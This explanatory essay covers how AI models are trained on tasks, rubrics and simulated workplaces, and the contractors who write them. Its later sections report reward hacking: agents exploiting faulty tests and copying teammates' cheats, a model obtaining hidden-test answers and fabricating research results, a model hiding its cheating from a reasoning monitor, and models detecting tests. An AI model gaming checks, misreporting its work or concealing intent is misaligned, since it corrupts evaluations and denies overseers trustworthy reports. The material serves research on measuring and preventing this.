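Samuel, DeepSeek and Alpöge all left part of the work to a machine search, which tries many possibilities and keeps the ones that score well, but people still had to write the rest.

| | What people wrote | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel's draughts program | The rules of draughts, the list of features and the method for adjusting weights | Most of the weights |
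| R1-Zero | The update formula, the answer format, and the questions with their answers and test cases | The model's parameters, and with them its ways of solving problems |
| The Riemann proof | The statement, Lean's rules of logic and the mathematics in Mathlib | The proof, with Alpöge working alongside the model |

R1-Zero also learned from a huge amount of text, nearly all written for other purposes. Nobody at DeepSeek wrote down how to solve an equation, but every mathematics question needed a correct answer. If the clerk in the receipts example had recorded the wrong total, the update would have pushed the model away from the right one.

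Each answer that someone supplies can support a great deal of training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts, and its figures imply a set of roughly 208,000 questions. On average, each question was used for about 26 attempts, many of them thousands of words long, and its answer could be as short as a single number. These figures don't show how long it takes to write a good check for work that doesn't end in a number.

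### Rules that people already had

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks researchers rely too much on machine learning. In a 2021 column for Communications of the ACM, he accepts that machines had to learn to recognise faces from examples, because nobody could state the rules. But he objects to using this approach where people do know the rules. Researchers had trained a program on billions of examples to solve Rubik's Cube, whose rules are simple. Companies were turning their standard operating procedures into data so that a machine could relearn them. Kambhampati compares this to a new employee who refuses to read the firm's procedures and insists on working them out by watching.

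He considers this dangerous as well as wasteful. A system that learns its own concepts from raw data may share none of them with its users, who then can't easily question or correct its decisions. One commercially approved program for detecting skin cancer, for example, was easily misled by surgical ink next to harmless moles, and doctors had no way to tell it to ignore the ink.

The usual reply is that human knowledge can hold a machine back. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly built in what they knew, and that simpler methods using more computing power had then done better. DeepSeek gave a similar reason for leaving imitation out of R1-Zero, arguing that a model that copies human reasoning can't do much better than its examples and may never try a method that people wouldn't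 use. R1-Zero's results support this for problems with definite answers, although DeepSeek then put some examples back to make R1's output readable.

Language models have also made part of Kambhampati's complaint out of date. A firm can now paste its expenses policy into a prompt, and the model will usually apply it without having to learn it from old claims. But occasional errors matter in a wages office or a benefits agency. A model may fail to apply a rule in its prompt, whereas a conventional program written to reject any expense over $75 without a receipt will do so every time. The firm could leave that rule to the program and use the model for cases like the $64 dinner at the airport, where the clerk had reasons that nobody wrote into the policy.

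## Who writes the tests that language models are trained on?

DeepSeek could train R1-Zero on mathematics because the questions came with answers, which most office work lacks. A firm may have thousands of old spreadsheets, but it seldom has a record of what each one was for or a program that can check whether it is good. AI companies therefore pay people to turn pieces of office work into exercises that a model can attempt and a computer can mark.

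### A pivot table as an exercise

In the Excel exercise that Epoch AI describes, the model has to build a pivot table, a summary that groups rows of data and adds them up. An invented version shows the parts:

| Part | In this exercise |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Make a pivot table of March revenue by region." |
| Simulated application | A copy of a spreadsheet program, in which the model can click, type and open menus |
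| Starting data | Four orders: North $400, South $250, South $300, and North $150, which the customer returned |
| Checker | A program that compares the model's table with a reference solution: North $400, South $550 |

The reference solution leaves out the returned order, but the instruction doesn't mention returns. A model that counted the order would get $550 for both regions and fail, although some offices would want that table. The writer has to add "excluding returns" to the instruction or let the checker accept both answers. Caminer's team at Lyons had to make a similar choice about teashop wages.

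Together these parts form a **training environment**, a simulated workplace or tool in which a model attempts tasks and a checker scores the outcome. Developers use copies of software because a model that practised on the real thing would send real emails and move real money. *Echoverse*, by Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, describes how Microsoft Research built copies of applications for jobs such as booking accommodation and transferring money. If a task involves changing data, the checker compares the application's database before and after the attempt, so a model that reports a booking it never made will fail.

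A language model makes the final comparison, so an answer of $288 can match a reference of $287.62. It receives only the outcome and the reference, not the agent's account of its work. It also ignores extra changes, so an agent that stars an email while marking it as read still passes. Presumably, an agent that deleted a different email would also pass.

Training on a poor copy of a website can make a model worse. When Pandya and colleagues trained a model on copies that looked right but lacked much of the original's behaviour, its accuracy on real websites fell from 80% to 75%. Training on more complete copies of the same kinds of site raised it to 85%. In another test, repairing a single environment raised the trained model's score from 16.2% to 38.5%.

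### What the exercises cost

Barber and Denain gathered information for Epoch AI in early 2026 from 18 people at AI laboratories and the startups that supply them. Specialised startups build many of the environments, as do companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-written answers and labels. The laboratories also have their own teams, and some software companies work with the laboratories on environments for the companies' products.

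| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its checker | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Computing power to train a model on one task | About $2,400 |

One copy of Excel can hold hundreds of tasks. If it holds 200, a $300,000 copy adds $1,500 to the cost of each task, and a $20,000 copy adds $100. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, provided the estimate for computing power. If that estimate is right, a faulty task can waste more money on computing power than the buyer saved by choosing a cheap task. The other prices are also rough because they come from a few people in a secretive trade, many of whom sell the product.

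Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments within a year, according to a September 2025 report that Barber and Denain cite. By comparison, OpenAI expected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

Several of the people interviewed wanted the model to pass at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, so that tasks would be difficult but possible. A model that passes 2% of the time has a 15% chance of passing at least once in eight attempts and a 73% chance in 64. If the model never passes, the task may be impossible, so a second person has to solve it without seeing the answer. Once the model passes about 70% of the time, developers may discard the task and move on to harder ones.

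The people interviewed said that finding experts was easier than managing them. Companies had to check that contractors weren't using a chatbot to write the tasks, and that models with high scores had actually done the work. Knowledge of the job and skill at instructing models mattered more than training in machine learning.

### Marking work that has no single right answer

Suppose the sales director also wants a memo explaining why revenue in the North has fallen. Thousands of different memos would be acceptable, so a program can't compare the model's memo with a single reference. A specialist can write a rubric instead. A second language model, the grader, then gives each criterion a mark of 1 if the memo meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine the marks like this:

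score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct fall in revenue, 12% | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Names the loss of one large customer as the main cause | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends something the sales team could do | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fits on one page | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Memo A scores (5 + 4 + 1)/12, or 0.83, and memo B scores (4 + 2 + 1)/12, or 0.58. Each memo meets three of the four criteria, so without weights both would score 0.75 and training would not favor A. But memo B still gets more than half the points despite its wrong figure, much as the $200 dinner passed the expense rubric. Some rubrics therefore subtract points for particular mistakes.

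The grader also needs enough information about the work to judge it. For spreadsheets, *Agent-R²* (2026) gives it the recalculated values, the formulas and pictures of the pages. A picture alone wouldn't show whether a number came from a working formula or the model had typed it in.

Writing a criterion that a grader applies correctly takes several attempts. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts at Surge AI do it. The expert marks a sample answer by hand and checks that the grader agrees, then edits the answer so that the correct mark changes and checks that the grader's mark changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the grader counted "his heart" as alliteration. The expert had to specify that alliteration meant repeating the stressed consonants at the start of words. Beck's programmers similarly checked that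 each new test failed before they wrote the code.

Rubric authors also have to work out what the user wants. If someone summarises an economics article in fluent Spanish and asks for help with their Spanish, a rubric based on a literal reading of the request would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary, which that person doesn't need. At Surge AI, authors restate the user's purpose before writing criteria, and a second expert reviews the result.

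### Whether rubric scores improve a model

Gunjal and colleagues, who work for the data company Scale AI, tested rubrics on medical questions. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the rubric requires answers to recommend about 150 over the first four hours, because correcting the problem too quickly is risky. The rubric gives this dose and the formula equal weight.

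In one comparison, researchers trained copies of a small model on about 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by doctors. They then scored each copy on 1,000 other conversations from the test.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitate expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader gives a mark out of 10 with no other guidance | 23.9% |
| Grader compares the attempt with a reference answer | 31.7% |
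| Grader uses a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Grader uses a rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| Grader uses a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best method scored 12 percentage points higher than grading with a plain mark out of 10, but only about four points higher than grading by comparison with a reference answer. Doctors' rubrics did about as well as rubrics a model derived from reference answers. Much of the experts' contribution may therefore be providing a good answer rather than listing its qualities. In all three rubric methods in the table, the grader read the whole rubric and chose one overall mark instead of using the formula above. Removing the labels for each criterion's importance made little difference.

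The researchers used the same grading model in training and in their main tests, so the trained models may partly have learned to produce what that grader scores highly. But on a multiple-choice science test, where this wouldn't help, models trained with rubrics still scored about 7% higher than models trained with a plain mark out of 10.

In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used rubrics to help train a model for office work. Experts in ten fields, including insurance, construction and law, had written 1,465 tasks for Surge AI based on real documents that were typically 27 pages long. Each task had about 11 criteria. In the first round of training, the model learned without scores to give the answers it would have given after reading feedback on an earlier attempt. The next two rounds used rubric scores.

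| Stage | Similar document tasks where the model met every criterion | Average score on GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.0% | 0.571 |
| After feedback | 13.0% | 0.742 |
| After first round of rubric scores | 24.5% | 0.703 |
| After second round of rubric scores | — | 0.746 |

GDPval is a set of professional tasks that often require a finished file, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Rubric scores clearly helped with work like the training tasks, but nearly all the improvement on GDPval came from the feedback round. That feedback addressed the rubrics' criteria, so the experts' work helped even before anyone used it for scoring. Surge AI and Scale AI sell this kind of data, so they have an interest in showing that it works, though these results include details that a seller might have left out.

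Rubrics can also supplement exact checks by catching mistakes they miss. The update described earlier rewarded a model whose two mistakes in a folder of receipts happened to cancel out. According to a survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), some researchers now use rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right.

### The people who write the criteria

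*You Could Be Next*, a 2026 article by Josh Dzieza for The Verge and New York Magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 people who produce training data. Some write rubrics, while others review them, use them to mark chatbots' answers, or write the ideal answer. Others supply the starting data. At Mercor, teams of lawyers, bankers or consultants pretend to be colleagues at an imaginary company and write a hundred or more documents for it, such as meeting notes and financial forecasts. A second team then uses this material to look for tasks the model can't do.

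One worker, whom Dzieza calls Katya, had been a journalist and then a marketing writer until AI took over much of that work. Mercor hired her to write requests, ideal answers and detailed checklists, and each set took several hours. She enjoyed it and the pay was good, but the project stopped after two days and Mercor soon cancelled it. Like others, she didn't know which AI company she was working for. Mercor also required her to install monitoring software. In another worker's case, the software recorded everything he did on his computer and could lead to deductions for time it classed as unproductive.

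Nearly everyone Dzieza spoke to said projects became more demanding and paid less as they went on. A retail specialist had eight hours for each task, then five, then three and a half. She ended up breaking the data companies' rules by asking chatbots to help her write problems that chatbots couldn't solve.

Pay for this work varies widely. Mercor ended a project that paid $21 an hour for describing videos, then offered the same work at $16. A playwright was making $10,000 a month from data work, and in October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article that ran in The Star. That averages at least $133 per contractor per day, but a typical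 hourly wage can't be calculated without knowing their hours.

A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that the work was project-based and could "extend, pause, or end at any time", and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. A screenwriter whose account Longreads excerpted was hired for and fired from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tried to give workers as much notice of changes as possible, and other companies gave similar responses. Plaintiffs in three class-action lawsuits accuse Mercor of treating people as independent contractors while controlling them like employees.

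People with grievances may have been more willing to talk, so these interviews can't show how common such experiences are. But the company and the workers agree that the work can stop without warning. One reason is that a laboratory orders a batch of tasks, trains a model on them and then decides what it needs next.

The work can also run out because the model improves. A linguist on one project used to submit three or four rubrics a week for questions that the model got wrong. By late 2025 the model could find the right paper on almost any obscure theory or language he asked about, and he was lucky to finish one rubric a week. The project ended, and five months later he still had no work.

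These accounts help assess the claim that writing everything down takes as much work as it ever did. If each of Surge AI's 1,465 tasks took eight hours, as the retail specialist's did at first, the total would be 11,720 hours, or about six years of one person's work, before any review. The first version of XCON took about three person-months, but it covered only simple orders for one company's computers, while Surge AI's tasks covered ten fields. People still put a great deal of effort into formalising work, but each hour may now cover more of it.

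### Which jobs have tests

AI companies keep most of their training tasks private, but anyone can count the public tests. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compared 29 benchmarks with the US government's list of 923 occupations and their tasks. A language model matched the benchmarks' questions to those tasks. Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it, and an occupation as covered if it had at least one covered task.

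| | Covered | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 208 | 923 |
| Computing and mathematics | 29 | 36 |
| Law | 5 | 7 |
| Office and administration | 21 | 51 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 | 89 |
| Education and libraries | 9 | 62 |
| All tasks | 924 | 18,797 |

The tests cover 208 occupations, 23% of the total, but only 5% of tasks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Money seems to influence what people test. For example, lawyers' tasks have plenty of coverage, while those of legal secretaries and court clerks have hardly any, although AI could affect all three occupations about equally.

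Mercor sells tests like these, so it benefits if people believe that more are needed. It acknowledges that its list is incomplete and therefore underestimates coverage. It also left out benchmarks that leading models had already mastered, and limited how many it included from any one group of jobs. The map is better evidence of what outsiders can measure than of what models have been trained on. Models may be able to do the work of an occupation it shows as uncovered, and AI companies may already be working on that occupation.

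### Four ways to write down someone's work

Rubric writers belong to a line of people who have put other people's work, or their own, into an exact form.

| | What they write | Who writes it | Who owns it | How widely people reuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-study clerk | The method and time for each operation | Planning office staff who watch workers | The employer | By everyone who does that job in the workshop |
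| Systems analyst | The inputs, calculations and outputs of an office system, and data to test it | An analyst who questions managers and clerks | The firm that commissions the system | In one firm for years, and sometimes in another, as when the LEO team adapted Lyons's payroll for Ford |
| Knowledge engineer | If-then rules | An engineer who interviews specialists | The organisation that builds the program | On every case the program handles, such as XCON's 80,000 orders |
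| Rubric writer | Criteria for a good result, often with an ideal answer | A specialist in the work | A data company or AI laboratory | In training one or more models, which may then serve millions of people |

In the first three occupations, someone other than the worker writes down the rules of the work. Rubric writers usually describe their own field, and can use ordinary English because a language model does the marking. The Stanford researchers had hoped for something similar when they built tools that let doctors correct MYCIN's rules. Reviewers and project managers still check what the specialists write, but they don't have to turn it into code.

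Ownership has also moved further from the workplace. Taylor's cards belonged to a firm that still needed machinists, whereas a rubric writer's customer may never employ anyone in the writer's profession. Barber and Denain report that laboratories pay four or five times as much for exclusive use of an environment or task, and that suppliers can otherwise sell it to several laboratories. Confidentiality agreements stop the writers from describing their work in detail, so they can't easily use their experience to ask for better pay. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Dzieza that the writers might need something like a union to own the data collectively, so that companies couldn't play them off against one another.

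The wage rules in Lyons's payroll program were useful for as long as the firm paid people by them, whereas a training task and its rubric lose their value once the model usually passes the task. The model keeps what it learned, though, and can use it in firms that had no part in writing the task.

It is still uncertain how far rubrics from one field help in another. After the first round of training on rubric scores, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen's model earned at least 90% of the points on 33.7% of GDPval tasks from sectors missing from its training, up from 20.0% before any training. In a smaller experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on about 320 requests with rubrics, and grading all the attempts cost only about $12. The model's scores rose for three passes through the requests and then fell. The largest gains were in style and format, and the improvement on a different test was too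 small to distinguish from chance.

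## What goes wrong when a machine is optimised to pass the test?

Under the expense firm's rubric, a $200 dinner was approved because a good explanation made up for a zero on cost. As long as people write their own claims honestly, the firm just pays for an occasional expensive dinner. But suppose the firm trains a model to write the claims and scores its attempts with the same rubric. Some attempts will, by chance, contain exaggerated explanations. Those attempts score higher, so training makes exaggeration more likely, and the model may end up exaggerating the explanation for every expensive dinner.

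A hand-written program with a gap in its rules goes wrong only when a case falls into the gap. Robodebt did enormous harm this way, though nobody designed it to seek out people with uneven earnings. A system trained on a score tries many approaches and keeps whatever scores well, so it tends to find the gap and use it more and more. In 2016, OpenAI researchers described a program they had trained on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

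Passing a test by cheating is called reward hacking. DeepSeek's update formula makes it a particular problem on hard tasks. If seven honest attempts fail and an eighth passes by cheating, the eighth gets a weight of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. Developers can close each gap as they find it, but Rich and Waters had already compared requirements to contracts, which can't bind someone determined to cheat.

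### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described a similar problem in monetary policy. Economists had found seemingly stable statistical relationships between interest rates and money growth, but these tended to break down once a central bank used them to steer the economy. **Goodhart's law** is now better known in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

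Suppose an attempt's score is its real quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. If someone picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 attempts, it will on average be better than a random one, but only by half as much as its score suggests, because the other half of its lead comes from error. Training on the score can do more damage than picking by it, because a model can learn to produce errors that raise its score. The score may then keep rising while the quality of the work falls.

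People responded to measurement in much the same way long before language models existed. V. F. Ridgway collected examples in *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* (1956). An American employment agency judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held, so the interviewers hurried through them and spent too little time finding people jobs. Soviet factories with monthly quotas rushed to meet them in the last days of the month and put off repairs.

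Adding measures didn't solve the problem. The sociologist Peter Blau, who studied the employment agency, found that when interviewers competed to place the most people, some hid vacancies from their colleagues. Ridgway concluded that single measures, several separate measures and weighted combinations could all harm an organisation's overall performance. He also thought people would probably treat a measure as defining what mattered in their job, even if managers had introduced it only for information.

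Ridgway's cases can't show how common this behaviour was, but they do show that it isn't peculiar to machines. Machines can search on a much larger scale. An interviewer could try only a few ways of raising the count in a week, whereas R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training.

### When most accepted answers are wrong

Suppose a checker accepts every good answer but also accepts 2% of bad ones. If *g* is the share of attempts that are good, the share of accepted answers that are good is:

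*g* / (*g* + 0.02 × (1 − *g*))

The result depends heavily on how hard the task is. For 1,000 attempts:

| | 5% of attempts are good | 0.5% of attempts are good |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers, all accepted | 50 | 5 |
| Bad answers | 950 | 995 |
| Bad answers accepted | 19 | About 20 |
| **Share of accepted answers that are good** | **72%** | **20%** |

The checker makes about the same number of mistakes in both columns, but the harder task has far fewer good answers. Training makes every accepted answer more likely, and on the harder task four out of five accepted answers are bad. To get the share of good answers among those accepted back to 72%, the checker could accept only about 0.19% of bad ones. When good answers become ten times rarer, the checker has to accept bad ones about a tenth as often to keep that share the same.

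Pass rates can hide this problem. With this checker, a model that can't do the task at all would still pass 2% of the time, which could be enough for developers to train it on the task. If a model passes 3% of the time, only about a third of those passes are good.

The calculation is also optimistic, because the 2% applies to the bad answers a model gives before training. Training shifts the mix towards bad answers that the checker accepts. A proof checker such as Lean's avoids most of this problem, because it accepts almost no false proofs.

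Checkers can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests taken from real software projects may reject valid solutions, because programmers wrote them to confirm one particular change. If the checker above also rejected half of the good answers, the share of accepted answers that are good would fall from 72% to 57% on the easier task. Relaxing the tests would let more good answers through, but might let through more bad ones too.

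The people who build training environments worry most about accepting bad answers. Those Barber and Denain interviewed consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as an environment's most important quality. One said, in terms a software tester would recognise, that "Soundness matters most". Another said that checking a grader against reward hacking took "many many iterations". Eighteen interviews can't establish how often models cheat, but these people have dealt with the problem directly and pay for the extra work.

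### Passing the tests and getting the work accepted

Programming is a good field for comparing test results with the quality of the work, because projects have both automatic tests and maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. On average, 38% of its attempts passed the maintainers' tests, which it hadn't seen. METR's researchers then read 15 attempts, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to be added to the project.

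All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each one. The original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average, so the model had done a useful share of the work. But the sample was tiny, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers.

In March, a larger comparison by METR (2026) dealt with both problems. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models without knowing who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its changes.

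On this scale, the models' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their score on the automatic tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. Some changes failed to fix the original problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards.

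Most of these failures could have happened without cheating. The tests didn't measure everything the maintainers wanted, and training mainly on such tests puts little pressure on a model to improve at the rest. The models also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer, and METR thought better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes* listed no later comparison of this kind.

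Results from newer models suggest that a large gap remains between passing tests and completing assignments when the requirements are scattered. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, describes SWE-CoWork, a simulated software company with 101 assignments. Each assignment came with 26 simulated colleagues, who held different and sometimes conflicting information the agent needed. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that checked whether their changes worked, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

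Those percentages measure different things, so some gap is inevitable. If an assignment had six unrelated tests and an agent had a 63% chance of passing each, it would pass all six only 6% of the time. The result is therefore better evidence of agents struggling to finish complicated assignments than of agents exploiting the tests.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up reward hacking from one another without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial and two open models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which correct code would fail one faulty test. An agent cheated if it wrote code to satisfy the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. It could instead submit correct code or report the test.

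Some agents worked in teams with a shared record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. The main results come from several different experiments:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted work | 33% |
| After seeing only honest work | 4% |
| After seeing a cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
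| After seeing a cheat, usually one that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |

Vaid traced the 33% to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. The sentence described the checker accurately and didn't permit cheating, but many agents acted as if cheating were allowed.

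Vaid suggests that agents copy an accepted cheat because it gives them both permission and a method, and the experiments support both explanations. When the record included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission mattered. But most agents still copied the cheat, which was the only working example of how to pass.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see code from six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen any earlier work. When fresh agents took over using only the first agents' notes, 39%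 cheated.

Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early enough. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The percentages don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary projects, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and no honest solution could pass the faulty test. The comparisons between conditions are more informative. They suggest that a developer who runs agents in teams needs to reject bad work and also keep it out of the shared record.

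### How far the remedies help

Hiding the tests stops a model from writing code that only produces the expected answers. METR hid the tests in its 2025 comparison and found no attempts tailored to them. Several agents instead found the maintainers' finished solution online, and METR excluded those attempts. Hiding tests doesn't make them check more of the code's behaviour, and the attempts that passed still had other faults.

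A second checker helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two checkers each accept 2% of bad answers, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only 0.04% of bad answers get past both, so 93% of accepted answers on the harder task above are good. If half of the bad answers that get past one checker also get past the other, only 33% of accepted answers are good. Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers often wrote programs that failed on the same inputs, which is a reason to expect some overlap. Combining different kinds of checker should reduce it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats written to pass the tests.

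A good detector of cheating can become less useful when its verdict is part of the training score. Vaid cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, who used a monitor to read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they added the monitor's verdict to the training score and trained hard against it, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed that it intended to. Developers who want to know whether a model cheats therefore have a reason to keep some checks out of training.

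Human reviewers notice faults that tests miss, but they are slow and inconsistent, as the 68% acceptance rate for human changes shows. They also let faults through. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, tracked 6,774 agent-written changes and 5,044 human changes after they were merged into the same popular open-source projects over the same period. The odds that a change later needed fixing were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of agents' changes would. About 70% of the fixes to agents' changes came from the agent that wrote the change, which limits the burden on people. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of problem, so the comparison can't isolate the quality of their code.

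More detailed rubrics can capture some of what reviewers look for. Hyrax (2026), a company blog, describes FrontierCode, a test from the coding-agent company Cognition. More than 20 maintainers from 36 projects wrote its criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest tasks. At an assumed $50 an hour, 40 hours costs $2,000, the top of the usual price range for a training task. FrontierCode suggests that experts can write a much stricter standard than ordinary tests apply. It doesn't show whether a model trained on that standard would write better code or learn to exploit the criteria.

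### Do newer models cheat less?

Barber and Denain reported in early 2026 that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, though they gave no figures. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead of exploiting it, so it had evidently detected the problem.

Results for one model don't establish a trend, and the ranking of models may depend on the test. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

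The strongest evidence against steady improvement comes from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), published in June. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The cheating included obtaining information about hidden tests and expected answers, and it was common enough to make METR's main measurement unreliable. That measurement, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

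| How METR treated attempts that cheated | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours |
| Counted them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model could do. It also noted that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But according to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged in its own report on GPT-5.6 that the model had cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

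If a later model is caught cheating less often, it may be cheating less or hiding it better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was easy to see, and wrote that it might worry more if it saw much less misconduct in future models. It argues that outsiders can't rule out better concealment by testing a model before its release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In November 2026, researchers writing in METR's *Notes* compared 19 tests of models' behaviour with 36 tests of their abilities, and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the simulated surroundings looked fake.

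## Which work resists automatic checking, and does that protect it now?

METR could tell that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated because there was an agreed standard for completing the tasks honestly. Much paid work has no such standard, and Karpathy expects machines to take over that work last. In 2003, economists similarly expected computers to struggle with tasks whose rules nobody could state. That prediction held for a while and then failed, so Karpathy's needs scrutiny too.

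Whether people can write down the steps of a job and whether they can cheaply check the result are separate questions, which gives four combinations:

| | Cheap to check | Expensive or impossible to check |
|---|---|---|
| **People can write down the steps** | Calculating wages | Forecasting whether a pension fund can pay its members in 2060 |
| **Nobody can write down all the steps** | Finding a proof that Lean will accept | Choosing a head teacher |

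Conventional programs took over calculations throughout the top row. A pension forecast follows agreed formulas, so a computer can produce one even though nobody will know for decades whether it was right. The aircraft vibrations that LEO calculated belong in the same cell. Automating work whose steps people knew has therefore never required an easy way to check the results.

Models trained on scores are now starting to do the work in the bottom-left cell. If a lack of checks protects any work, that work must be in the bottom-right cell, where translation no longer belongs.

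### Scoring whole occupations

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, tried to measure how easily a model could practise each American occupation. They used the 17,951 tasks in O\*NET, the Labor Department database that replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. A language model first decided whether each task needed a body, and gave it zero if it did, as it did for 43.9% of tasks. It marked the others from 1 to 10 on eight questions, including whether anyone can verify the result, whether software can imitate the setting and how quickly feedback arrives. If *m* is the average of the eight marks, the task's score is:

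(*m* − 1) / 9 × 100

| Occupation or group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Data entry keyers | 76.1 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 75.2 |
| Tax preparers | 70.9 |
| All computing and mathematics | 56.1 |
| All construction | 7.6 |
| Dishwashers | 0 |

Many jobs at the top of the list are ones that economists already called routine, and the LEO computer was doing one routine task, calculating wages, in 1954. Work that people can write down as steps is often easy to check as well, so the two predictions mostly agree about clerks. They differ more over jobs such as operating a power plant, where instruments show at once whether an action worked. Dishwashers score zero because their work is manual, even though the results are easy to check.

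Verification received some of the lowest marks of the eight questions, which suggests that a lack of easy checks is a common obstacle. But the overall score is an average, so, like the rubric that approved the $200 dinner, it can hide a low mark on one question. A task marked 9 on seven questions and 1 on verification would score 77.8, above the average for data entry keyers. Two other language models produced very similar rankings, but all the models could share the same mistakes, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink haven't yet compared the scores with what firms actually automate.

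### Results that arrive late, or only once

Lenders automated much of mortgage approval decades ago, although it lacks fast checking, one of Wei's five properties, and so might be expected to resist automation. A bank employee who approves a 20-year mortgage may wait years to learn whether the borrower can repay it, and never learns how the applicants the bank refused would have done. But slow results delay automation only until enough old cases have built up, and lenders already had records of thousands of old loans. Statisticians could check their predictions against whether those loans had been repaid.

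A merger between two companies is harder to check automatically because it happens only once. The directors can watch the combined firm's profits, but they can't see what the two firms would have earned apart. Past mergers involved different companies in different markets, and a simulated merger is only as reliable as its assumptions.

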